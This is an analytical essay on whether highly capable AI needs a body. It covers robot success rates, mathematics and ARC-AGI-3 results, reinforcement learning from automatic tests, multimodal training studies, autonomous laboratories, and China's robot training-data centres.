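### How reliable the robots are

The best published success rates come from tasks that developers chose to show. Wu and colleagues instead used a fixed list of 100 tabletop tasks, gave each model 130 demonstrations per task, and tested it on four kinds of robot. Their best model, trained on 20,000 hours of robot data, completed only 17% of its attempts and on average got about a third of the way through a task. Another model, π0.5, completed 13%. On a simulated benchmark, the best model succeeded 87% of the time even with randomised backgrounds, lighting and clutter, so high scores in simulation are a poor guide to how often a real robot will finish a job.

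Many of the real-robot results also come from few attempts. Zheng and colleagues usually tested each of two trained copies of a model ten times per task. If a robot succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. An average over several tasks is more certain than a result for one task. Wu and colleagues made only 15 attempts per task and robot, but they ran 22,500 in total, so their low averages are unlikely to be due to bad luck.

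Even a 99% success rate may be too low for unattended work. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, or 300 an hour if it never has to wait. At 99%, about three boxes an hour would go wrong, and somebody would have to deal with them. Robots are clearly more reliable than this at some tasks. Generalist shows a robot packing blocks more than 1,800 times in a row, which would be almost impossible with a 1% failure rate.

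Longer jobs are harder because each step is another chance to fail. If a robot completed each step with GEN-1.5's 83% success rate and couldn't recover from mistakes, it would finish a ten-step job only 16% of the time. Generalist's robots do sometimes recover, for instance by putting down a washer and gripping it again. Such recoveries could matter more for real work than a slightly higher average success rate.

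Independent teams have replicated little of this work. To repeat Generalist's experiments from scratch, another team would need hundreds of thousands of hours of comparable recordings. Wu and colleagues have released their code, model and benchmark data, which makes their results easier to check. They also tested other developers' models under the same conditions as their own, though the comparison is less convincing because they built the model that performed best.

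## How far abstract ability has come without robot training

If highly capable AI needs a body, systems without one should stall somewhere in abstract work. They have improved quickly on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The problems are unpublished, each has a definite answer that a program can check, and models may search the web and run code. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13%, which in 2025 could have been taken as a sign of stalling. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set.

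OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of those 48 problems with their solutions, so it could have trained Astra on some of them. But remembering all 28 answers would give a score of only 58%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, whose developer did not fund the test, scored 87.8%, according to a comparison by the software company Vellum. Leaked answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise.

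Progress in software is less complete. Vellum reports that Astra scored 63.9% on internal database migration tasks, up from 42.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a broader index of coding ability, Astra scored 67.0 and two Claude models scored 67.2 and 68.1. These systems still fail many long software tasks, but Astra's 21-point gain on the migration tasks suggests that progress has not levelled off.

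### Learning an unfamiliar game by playing it

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to what advocates of embodiment care about, because it requires learning by acting. It consists of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The player must try things, notice what changes, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reported two sets of scores for Astra, each obtained with a different harness (the software that connects the model to the game).

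Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

At the same maximum effort setting, the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with the other. Its weights and training were identical, so a lack of physical experience can't explain the 36-point difference, which must come from how the harness handled the model's memory and context.

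With the second harness and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage on this measure because a machine might need to explore far more to learn the same rules. Astra in effect built a world model during play, with notes in shorthand on where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make in what order.

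ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have closed-ended goals and deterministic rules, so the same move in the same position always has the same effect, which isn't guaranteed for physical actions such as twisting the lid of a jar.

These results are evidence about whether an AI needs a body, but they show little about whether text alone is enough, because the leading models also train on images. Their developers do not publish the full training data, so outsiders can't rule out that it contains some recordings from robots. Still, none of these systems learned mathematics through having a body of its own. Anyone who claims that highly capable AI needs a body must now define "highly capable" as more than solving research-level problems with checkable answers, or include physical skill in the definition.

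### Consequences that come from software

There is a middle position, which Ma and Narayanan's digital agent illustrates: a learner needs to experience the consequences of its actions, but a computer can supply them. Much of the recent training in mathematics and programming works this way. Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. One round of reinforcement learning might go as follows:

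1. **Attempt.** The model writes eight programs. They differ because it picks each piece of text at random, according to the probabilities it predicts.
2. **Automatic test.** Another program runs all eight on lists whose medians it already has. Six of them go wrong on lists with an even number of entries, where the median is the average of the middle two. The other two pass.
3. **Reward.** Each program that passes earns 1 and each one that fails earns 0.
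4. **Update.** The training algorithm makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

A simple version of the update is

θ ← θ + η × (1/8) × Σ (*r*<sub>i</sub> − *r̄*) ∇ log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>i</sub>).

θ stands for the model's weights and η for the size of the step. *y*<sub>i</sub> is one of the programs, π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>i</sub>) is the probability that the model gave it, and ∇ log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>i</sub>) is the change in the weights that would raise this probability fastest. *r*<sub>i</sub> is the program's reward and *r̄* is the average reward, here 0.25. The two successes therefore push the weights with a strength of 0.75 each, and the six failures push them the other way with a strength of 0.25 each.

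In a toy model where a single weight sets the log-odds of writing a correct program, one training step with a step size of 1 would raise the chance of success from 25% to about 29%. Real training repeats such steps over huge numbers of problems.

If all eight programs fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the round. The tests also limit what it can learn, because a program that gives right answers for every tested list and wrong answers for all others still earns full reward.

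In this procedure, the model receives feedback on whether the program it has just written works. That information was not in its training text, and getting it does not involve a body.

### Silver, Sutton and the era of experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning, predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that learning from experience will overtake learning from human data and become the main way agents reach superhuman ability. The Decoder, in *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, traces the idea to a 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson", where Sutton argued that general methods with massive computing power beat methods that rely on human insight.

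Silver and Sutton argue that human data can't take an AI system far beyond what people already know. Even a very clever agent trained on the thought of 300 years ago might reason about physics in Newton's terms. People got past Newton by forming hypotheses, running experiments and observing the results. Silver and Sutton say AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language, does something similar. It started from about 100,000 proofs by people and then generated 100 million more, using a proof checker to identify the valid ones.

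AlphaProof's experience was entirely digital. Silver and Sutton want future agents to have long streams of experience, to act through more than conversation, and to learn from rewards that come from the environment rather than from a person's judgment of the answer. Some of their examples involve the physical world, such as a health assistant that learns from its user's heart rate, or an agent that operates a telescope or a robot arm. Others, such as running code, need only a computer. Their view fits the middle position, since they want physical feedback for physical subjects such as medicine but give no reason to think that AI needs it for mathematics.

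Sutton is much more critical of language models. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He does not consider next-word prediction a real goal because it does not change the world. He said that a system without a goal has no standard for judging which of its actions were right. He also objected that language models do not keep learning from what happens during normal use.

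Patel replied that imitating people gives a model a starting point from which it can learn by trial and error. The median example supports him, because a network with random weights would almost never write a working program, and nearly every round would end with eight failures and no learning. AlphaProof also needed human proofs at the start.

Sutton's complaint about goals applies much better to pretraining than to the training that follows. A model rewarded for passing tests has a definite standard of success, and whether it passes does not depend on what a person would have said. His complaint about learning during use has held up better. Developers normally fix a model's weights before release, and Astra stored what it learned about each ARC game in its context and notes. But continued weight updates would resolve this complaint as well in a disembodied program as in a robot.

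### Robot training and language ability

Mathematics and coding scores can show that an AI gets far without robot training. To find out whether robot training would have taken it further, researchers have to compare matched models, trained with and without physical data, on non-physical tasks.

Early evidence came in 2023 from Google's PaLM-E, which was made by training existing language models further on pictures and robot tasks. Its developers compared the models' language skills before and after this training. On tests that required written answers, the version with 12 billion parameters lost 87% of its earlier performance, while the largest, with 562 billion, lost about 4%. Larger size seemed to reduce the loss, but even the largest model did not improve on these tests.

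Training for robot control still harms recent small models. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) describes a trial in which Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, was trained only on robot movements. Its score on POPE, a test that asks whether a given object is in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would earn about 50% on these yes-or-no questions, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, which is different from losing the ability to recognize objects. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary questions about pictures did not prevent the damage.

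Two other papers suggest that the loss is largely due to how developers train the models. *Actions as Language* (2025) attributes it to the mismatch between web data and robot data. Its remedy is to describe the robot's actions in ordinary language, which makes the two kinds of data more alike, and to train only a small set of added weights. The resulting robot controller kept the model's core abilities. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) combines the parameters of a robot controller with those of the original vision-language model, and reports recovering lost abilities without further training.

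If so, a network can hold both sets of skills, and a model need not lose its language ability when it is trained on robot data. But both methods aim to preserve what the model could already do, so neither is evidence that robot training improves abstract skills such as algebra.

Adding robot data to a finished model is also an unfair test of the idea that physical experience lays a foundation for thought, because an advocate would want the physical data in from the beginning. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), with LeCun as a senior author, did this in *Beyond Language Modeling*. They trained one model from scratch on 520 billion tokens of text, and others on the same amount of text plus another 520 billion tokens of video, captioned pictures, or a mixture that also contained robot navigation recordings paired with the actions the robots took.

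The researchers measured text ability by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average prediction penalty. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely continuations. On ordinary web text, the model with added video did slightly better than the text-only model, and the model with the full mixture did slightly worse. On a second, less familiar collection of text, all the multimodal models did slightly worse. Doubling the training data with pictures, video and robot recordings made almost no difference to predicting text.

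Perplexity is a blunt measure, so a small change in it could hide a real change in some kind of reasoning. These models also had only 1.5 billion parameters active at a time. The result does support LeCun on another point, because general video helped the models predict what a moving robot would see next more than extra navigation recordings did. But the result gives no sign of a broad benefit to language.

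### What pictures add to reasoning in words

Training on pictures seems to help models solve spatial problems described in words. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained models on 250 billion tokens of text, with or without another 75 billion tokens of pictures and accompanying text. Average scores on 16 text tests were about the same. On mazes and maps described only in words, the models trained with pictures did better, and their lead grew with model size. However, the captions that came with the pictures may explain part of the difference.

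The same lead authors then removed this uncertainty. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, gave two sets of models exactly the same text in the same order, but replaced every picture in one set with blank padding. They then fitted a scaling law to each:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + (*C*<sub>c</sub> / *C*)<sup>β</sup>

*L* is the error in predicting plain text, *C* is the computing power used, and the other letters are fitted constants. The exponent β was 0.198 for both sets, and the constant *E* was 1.829 for one and 1.831 for the other, so pictures barely changed the curve for text in general. This is close to the test needed to check the efficiency claim, with still pictures as the physical data.

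The average score on 15 general language tests hardly changed either. Spatial problems posed in words were an exception, as these scores for the largest models show.

| Text-only test | Trained with pictures | Trained with blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Average over six groups of spatial tasks | 44.25% | 39.87% |
| Planning how to build a tower of blocks | 27.6% | 21.0% |
| The same, with 5 to 12 blocks | 16.6% | 13.0% |

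Over the course of training, pictures helped planning most (5.2 points on average), followed by navigation and locating objects (about 3 points each). Average gains in geometry, physical common sense and spatial relations were within 0.6 points of zero. The overall lead from pictures varied with model size and was only 1.2 points for the second-largest pair. Each model was trained only once, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

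Increasing model size improved spatial scores far more than training on pictures did. Among models trained without pictures, the spatial average rose from 15.1% for the smallest to 39.9% for the largest, whereas pictures added 4.4 points. The largest model trained with pictures also failed the block task by attempting an illegal move about twice as often as its counterpart trained without them. In many of these cases, it tried to pick up a block that had another on top of it. Handling real blocks might fix this, but so might a program that checks each move.

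Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked inside models for the cause. They averaged a model's internal vectors for text and for pictures, and took the direction *v* from one average to the other, scaled to length 1. As the model worked on a problem in words, they removed that direction from its internal vectors *h*:

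*h* ← *h* − α(*h*·*v*)*v*

For example, with α = 1, *h* = (3, 4) and *v* = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), which is *h* with its component along *v* removed.

Chameleon-7B was trained on text and pictures from the start. Removing directions connected with vision from the model cut its accuracy by 27.6 percentage points at deciding, from a list of steps and turns, whether a walker ends up where they began. Its accuracy at evaluating logical expressions such as "not (true and false)" rose by 5.6 points. Removing random directions didn't have this effect, so the model was using something connected with vision to solve a problem without pictures.

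A model can depend on such a direction without reasoning better because of it, and the comparison with text-only models is mixed. In LLaMA-7B, removing Chameleon's direction made almost no difference. But in Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, removing the direction found in its vision-trained relative also harmed spatial tasks more than logical ones, by 18.5 points, so training on text had evidently built part of this structure already. The harm isn't always limited to spatial tasks either, since the same kind of intervention in a model called BAGEL lowered the score on school mathematics problems by 53.6 points.

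Models may fail to transfer even closely related skills between text and images. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) describes training one copy of a vision-language model on 20,000 questions about boards described in text, and another on the same questions with the boards shown as images. Each copy learned to locate objects perfectly in its own format, but the text-trained copy scored 20.8% on images and the image-trained copy scored 25.8% on text. If a model can't apply what it learned from pictures of boards to descriptions of the same boards, it would be optimistic to expect experience of handling objects to improve its legal reasoning without further help.

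Transfer from text to vision currently looks stronger than the reverse. *Magistral* (2025), a report on the French company Mistral's reasoning models, reports that reinforcement learning on text alone raised the score on a version of the MMMU-Pro test that presents its questions as images by 12 points, to 52.1%. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding more text to a fixed amount of visual data steadily improved models' understanding of pictures. According to *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), once a model reasons well in text, further reinforcement learning with pictures mainly improves its perception.

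The matched comparisons favour a narrow version of the efficiency claim, in which training on pictures helps a model track positions and plan arrangements, even when the task is in text. They give no reason to expect that pictures would help much with law, algebra or most other abstract work, or that robot data would help even that much. None of them tested text reasoning in a large model trained on a great deal of robot data from the start, so such training could still prove useful.

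### Where the sceptics still have a case

Spatial reasoning remains unreliable, and correct answers can hide the errors. *More Than Seeing* examined the reasoning behind 27 accepted answers and found substantive errors in nine. One model, asked to follow a route from animal to animal on a grid, moved right instead of down at one step but still named the correct destination. Errors like this would eventually cause a robot that planned its own route to collide with something.

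These were small models, none with more than 3 billion active parameters, so they are a poor guide to the best current systems. ARC-AGI-3 requires a model to keep track of positions, rotations and moving obstacles. Astra's scores range from 62.7% under the common conditions, which is well short of what people manage, to 98.6% with better memory. That improvement makes it difficult to blame the lower score on missing physical intuition.

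Open-ended research offers better evidence for the sceptics. One benchmark collects 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to the software company MindStudio, Astra solved two in its official run and five when allowed repeated attempts, both far below 97.6%. However, people with physical experience had not solved any of these problems either, and the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was also low a year earlier.

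AI models score highest on tasks where a program can check the answer, as a proof checker can with a new proof. Reinforcement learning also works best on these tasks. Much of research can't be checked this way. No test can determine whether a question is worth asking, and a robot's experience of handling objects wouldn't provide one. Some questions, though, can only be answered by physical experiment. To find out whether a new catalyst works, somebody has to make it and measure what it does.

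## Laboratory experiments as a source of new knowledge for AI

A chemist who measures how fast a new catalyst works acquires a fact, rather than a skill like the one a robot gains by practising gripping wet cups. The fact fits in a sentence, so any language model can then learn it by reading. Until somebody takes the measurement, though, a model can't get the answer by reading unless existing theory happens to predict it.

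AI may need new physical data even if it doesn't need a body. A technician can run an experiment and type in the result. The best chemist in the world would also have to wait for that result, so not knowing it doesn't mean a model lacks intelligence.

Published results also leave gaps. The investment firm a16z argues in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that researchers rarely publish failures and that some published measurements are too noisy to train good predictive models. The firm has invested in a company that sells a solution to these problems, but it is right that failures matter, because a model trained only on successful recipes can't distinguish recipes that failed from those nobody has tried.

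### Inside a closed-loop laboratory

A closed-loop laboratory uses each result to choose the next experiment. One that was looking for a new ceramic might work as follows:

1. A model reads publications and earlier results, predicts which materials should be stable, and proposes a recipe.
2. Robots weigh and mix the powders and heat them in a furnace.
3. An instrument directs X-rays at the product and records how they scatter, which depends on how the atoms are arranged.
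4. Software compares this pattern with the one it expects and estimates how much of the intended material the powder contains.
5. The result goes back to the model. Developers can adjust the model's weights, or simply include the result in what it reads before its next proposal.

The model should usually avoid recipes whose outcome it can already predict. If it gives a recipe a probability *p* of working, the average information from trying it, measured in bits, is

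*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

An experiment that can either succeed or fail yields an average of 1 bit of information when its chance of success is 50%, about 12 times the 0.08 bits it yields when that chance is 99%. A laboratory that chooses experiments with even odds will see about half of them fail, so it keeps the failed results as well as the successful ones.

The formula assumes that the measurement is right, but automated measurements can be unreliable. In 2023, the team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's A-Lab reported that its robots had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, and described them as new. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the results and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found the automated reading of the X-ray patterns unreliable. The predictions also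 assumed that each element occupied its own positions in the crystal, whereas in real materials different elements often share positions at random. Many of the compounds were therefore probably disordered materials that chemists already knew.

The robots did make powders, so the criticism concerns the fourth step rather than the second. An error in the fourth step affects everything that follows, because the model learns from the software's report, not from the powder itself. A faulty test that rewards a broken program causes the same problem, except that a programmer can rerun the program in seconds.

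### Laboratories that produce training data

Periodic Labs wants to use this loop to train AI. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk, who led Google DeepMind's materials-discovery project GNoME, founded the company in 2025. Maginative's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”* reports that each experiment can produce gigabytes of data, including from failed attempts, and that the company plans to train stronger models on this data. According to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, its first laboratory makes materials from powders, a cheap method for many solids, and its main goal is a high-temperature superconductor.

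Other companies are building similar laboratories. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab*, reports that Radical AI can make and characterise more than 25 alloys in a day, and that its system may be planning one experiment while it measures the product of another. Radical AI's chief science officer, Gerbrand Ceder, previously worked on Berkeley's autonomous laboratory. Rock-Torcivia names Lila Sciences, which has raised hundreds of millions of dollars, as a competitor. In October 2026, SLAC, a US national laboratory, announced that it would lead a government-funded project on autonomous discovery in catalysis (SLAC, 2026).

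A laboratory can run in a closed loop without training a general model. Medra, which opened an autonomous biology laboratory in San Francisco in April 2026, says that its software works with any developer's model and refines the experimental protocol between runs. The protocol can therefore improve while the language model's weights stay the same. To support Periodic's larger claim, researchers would have to train matched models with and without Periodic's laboratory data and test them on materials that were in neither model's training data. A new superconductor would be valuable, but it wouldn't show whether the discovery came from the training data, the robots or the number of attempts.

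### How many experiments fit into a year

If choosing and interpreting an experiment takes *d* days and performing it takes *e* days, the number of cycles that can follow one another in a year is

*N* = 365 / (*d* + *e*).

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude models designed small proteins to bind to chosen targets in sessions of 24 or 48 hours, but that laboratory testing still takes weeks. Based on this, the table assumes three weeks for a laboratory test. It also assumes ten seconds for a software test and three months to develop a new biological assay, which Medra says often takes months.

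| Kind of cycle | Time per cycle | Cycles a year |
|---|---|---|
| Running a software test | 10 seconds | About 3.2 million |
| Checking the purity of a finished chemical | 29 minutes (10 for the instrument, 19 for Claude's analysis) | About 18,000 |
| Designing and testing proteins | 23 days | 16 |
| Developing a new assay | 3 months | 4 |

Suppose a specialist used to spend four weeks on the protein design, which allowed 7.4 cycles a year. Cutting the design time to two days raises the number of cycles to 15.9, but eliminating it entirely raises the number only to 17.4. After the first big improvement, a faster model hardly helps unless the laboratory speeds up too.

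Some of the delay comes from scheduling rather than physics. The purity check took about ten minutes of instrument time, but the contract laboratory's report arrived four days after it first measured the sample. Anthropic calls this lag fairly standard, since chemists work through molecules one at a time and do other jobs in between. Automation could remove much of this waiting, but it can't shorten the time cells take to divide.

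Laboratories can also run many experiments at once. Suppose the right furnace temperature lies somewhere in a range of 1,024 degrees, and each trial shows only whether the furnace was too hot or too cold. Testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time takes ten trials, one after another. With 31 furnaces running at once, one round narrows the range to 32 degrees and a second narrows it to one. This takes 62 trials instead of ten, but only two rounds of waiting. The number of cycles a year is therefore a poor measure of how much a well-funded laboratory can learn.

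But parallel experiments cost money. Anthropic's *How scientists are using Claude to accelerate research and discovery* (2026) reports that one focused screen, in which biologists switch off selected genes to see what changes, can cost more than $20,000. The Lundberg Lab at Stanford is testing whether Claude picks better genes for such screens than the lab's scientists do. If it does, the lab would learn more from each screen without having to run screens any faster.

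Simulations can also filter out bad ideas. FORUM-AI, a project led by Berkeley Lab, aims to test hundreds of hypotheses in parallel on supercomputers and perhaps send the promising ones to robots. But many bad ideas can pass the filter. Claude screened its protein designs by computer before submitting them, and only 354 of 1,320 (27%) bound to their targets, though that is a good rate for a field where 10 to 15% is typical. Against one bacterial protein, none of the 90 designs was a confirmed success.

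### The enzyme discovery and the Copenhagen data

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery from a molecular biology laboratory it had set up that spring. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude found the enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

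Scientists asked Claude to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours, collected more than 200,000 genes and picked out 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA beside one of these genes, in viruses that infect bacteria. The scientists named the system ART. Its function is unknown, and nobody has shown that it can edit genes.

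Claude noticed the pattern, an array of repeated DNA accompanying a reverse transcriptase enzyme, without running an experiment, but other people had already done a great deal of physical work. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search through 1.9 billion protein clusters, which exist as data because biologists collected samples and sequenced their DNA. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*, a 2021 study of one of the viruses with this pattern had already described the enzyme and a non-coding region next to it. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic next used another team's 2022 measurements of RNA from infected bacteria, which showed that the repeats produce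 many small RNA molecules. Anthropic's scientists then put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria and detected small RNAs there too.

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had just finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research contained essentially the same finding. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, which summarises a New York Times report, says that his group had studied the enzymes for four years and, more than a year before the announcement, had identified the associated RNAs from the same 2022 data. Mestre had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and manuscripts to Claude.

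Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre did not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says information about his research may have reached the model in training, but he thinks it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

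The similarity between the findings can't settle this, because both groups used the same public recordings and could have reached the same result independently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Yoon and colleagues report that session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats directly in the DNA. This is evidence that the agent didn't simply copy an answer, but a transcript can't show everything that shaped the model's weights or the researchers' choice of where to look. An outside audit of the training data and of who had access to the conversations would be much better evidence.

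Even if Anthropic's account is entirely correct, the discovery rests on measurements from several other laboratories. If Mestre's work did reach the model, it also rests on his unpublished analysis of those measurements. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that many scientists may now hesitate to give unpublished results to such tools. That would deprive AI systems of some of the newest findings, which aren't available elsewhere.

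### Whether AI research can speed up through software alone

AI research can also run in a closed loop, in which an agent changes a training program, tests it on a small model and keeps the change if the error falls. Inc. Russia reports that Discovery Loop, which the former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean co-founded in August 2026, claims to have run more than 5,000 automated cycles of improving its models and infrastructure. A protein laboratory with a 23-day cycle would need about 315 years to complete 5,000 cycles in sequence. However, many of the software cycles may have achieved very little, and there is no evidence so far that the company's system can develop more powerful generations of AI by itself.

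Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such improvements might accelerate without additional hardware. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and each doubling of their research speed takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. If one doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months, and the one after that 6.75. But if each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, progress slows, with successive doublings taking 12, 18 and 27 months. So whether software progress accelerates depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

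Limited computing power may also hold it back. Code tests take seconds, but pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. If a research project spends half its time waiting for training runs, infinitely fast thinking can at most double its speed. Better researchers might need fewer or smaller runs. More chips would also help, but making them takes factories, equipment and months of processing.

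Chemistry, biology and manufacturing have harder limits, because the final test can't be done on a computer. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic had used Claude to find bacterial and viral relatives of the proteins that form vaults, hollow particles in animal cells whose function is unknown. The scientists could purify protein from fifteen of the candidates, and seven of those assembled into vault-like particles. The biochemist Edward Marcotte considered the search result unsurprising, since earlier research had hinted at such proteins, and thought the real advance was the experimental proof that the particles form.

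Robots may not remove this bottleneck soon. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots are not close to handling the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively. Getting new facts from experiments that involve such tasks therefore requires physical skill that robots lack, though people can supply it as long as there are enough of them.

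It isn't always clear which experiment to run, either. Fernholz reports in *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems* that the start-up Discovered Materials gave leading models several days on each of five open problems in materials science, and that the models made little headway. Advaith Sridhar, the start-up's co-founder, says that such problems are harder to state precisely than mathematical ones, where an answer is either right or wrong. A few days is a weak test of what the models could do with more time and computing power, or with a laboratory.

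In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei accepted that experiments can't go faster than the cells and animals they study, but predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He expected it to choose better experiments and invent better ways to measure. Both can save time because many delays come from testing the wrong idea or waiting for a visible effect. If a drug's benefit takes five years to appear, a faster computer won't shorten the trial, but a blood test that reliably predicts the benefit after three months would. Researchers could validate such a test using samples and outcomes from finished trials.

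## Who collects and controls data about physical places

The owners of factories, shops, homes and vehicles can control who sees records of what happens inside them, much as a laboratory can decide who sees its measurements of a new catalyst. Any number of developers can copy the same public web page in seconds. But to record how people pack boxes in a particular warehouse, a developer needs the owner's permission, sensors and somebody to pack the boxes, and has to pay for every hour.

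Yicai Global's *China Has Over 70 Embodied AI Training Centers, Report Says* (2026) summarises a study co-published by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. According to the study, nobody had systematically recorded the mix of vision, movement, joint torque and touch that robots learn from, so developers can't get it from the internet. China has responded by building training centres mainly to produce this data.

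### China's training centres

China adopted its five-year plan for 2026–2030 in March 2026. China Daily (2026) lists embodied AI among the plan's "future industries", alongside fields such as quantum technology and 6G. A passage translated in Six Degrees of Robotics' *China Just Made Physical AI the Center of Its Economy* promises to "coordinate the layout of embodied intelligence training grounds".

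Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026) describes a data farm in Wuhan with mock kitchens and bedrooms that cost 200 million yuan ($29 million) to build. Seventy trainers work eight-hour shifts, steering 46 robots that serve steamed buns, wipe tables and fold clothes. Other employees watch the video and label every few seconds of it with phrases such as "extend arm". The site produces about 100 hours of usable data a day, or a little over two hours per robot.

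Hindustan Times' *China will struggle to make money from humanoid robots* reports that a coffee-pouring robot at the same centre produces three useful hours of data out of every eight. Most of the rest contains errors that engineers don't want robots to learn. Some of it may still be useful, since Physical Intelligence found a use for failed attempts by labelling them as failures.

Counts of these centres vary. Hindustan Times cites the consulting firm Interact Analysis for a figure of 53 purpose-built centres, with 34 more under construction or planned. The Business Times' *From folding clothes to factory work* cites the same firm for 64 in operation at the end of April 2026, out of a total of at least 90. The study that Yicai Global summarises puts the number at more than 70 in operation by the end of June, with another 46 on the way. The counts probably use different definitions of a centre,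 but all of them show a large building programme.

About four-fifths of the centres have state backing, according to Hindustan Times. In many of them, a local government buys the robots and sells the data back to companies. A state-owned company owns 67% of the largest centre, in Beijing's Shijingshan district, and the robot maker Leju owns the other 33%.

Few companies could afford enough robot training data on their own. Corey Chan of the bank HSBC puts the cost at 500–700 yuan an hour. By one estimate, robots will need 100 million hours of data to learn a wide range of daily tasks, which would cost 50–70 billion yuan at that rate. Arab News reports that Chinese embodied AI companies raised a total of 93.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026.

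Local governments also have a reason to build training centres apart from data, because the centres create demand for local robot manufacturers. Up to 70% of the humanoid robots that China made in the first half of 2026 may have gone to such centres. The number of robots that a government buys is therefore a poor guide to how much useful data it expects.

Some of the data is public. The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics has released RoboMIND, which contains more than 300,000 recordings of two-armed robots and covers more than 700 tasks. Zhang's *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (2026) reports that total downloads doubled in a month. Xinhua's *A glimpse of embodied intelligence robot data and training base in Beijing* (2026) put them at 6 million in June. Download counts don't measure how many teams have trained a robot on the data.

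If each recording lasts between 30 seconds and two minutes, RoboMIND holds 2,500 to 10,000 hours. The same centre has delivered nearly 30,000 hours to partners, and industry clients take more than 70% of what it can produce. Outsiders can study a substantial sample of the data, but most of it probably goes to paying customers.

### How many hours this adds up to

If all 53 centres matched Wuhan's daily output, they would produce

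53 × 100 hours × 365 days ≈ 1.9 million hours a year.

At its November 2025 rate of 10,000 hours a week, the American company Generalist would collect about 520,000 hours of data a year. China's centres seem to collect almost four times as much, but that estimate depends heavily on its assumptions.

| Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| 53 centres at Wuhan's rate, every day of the year | 1.93 million |
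| 53 centres at Wuhan's rate, 250 working days | 1.33 million |
| 53 centres, each matching Shijingshan's reported output | 1.54 million |
| 53 centres with 20 robots each, at Shijingshan's output per robot | 0.31 million |
| Generalist, at its rate of November 2025 | 0.52 million |

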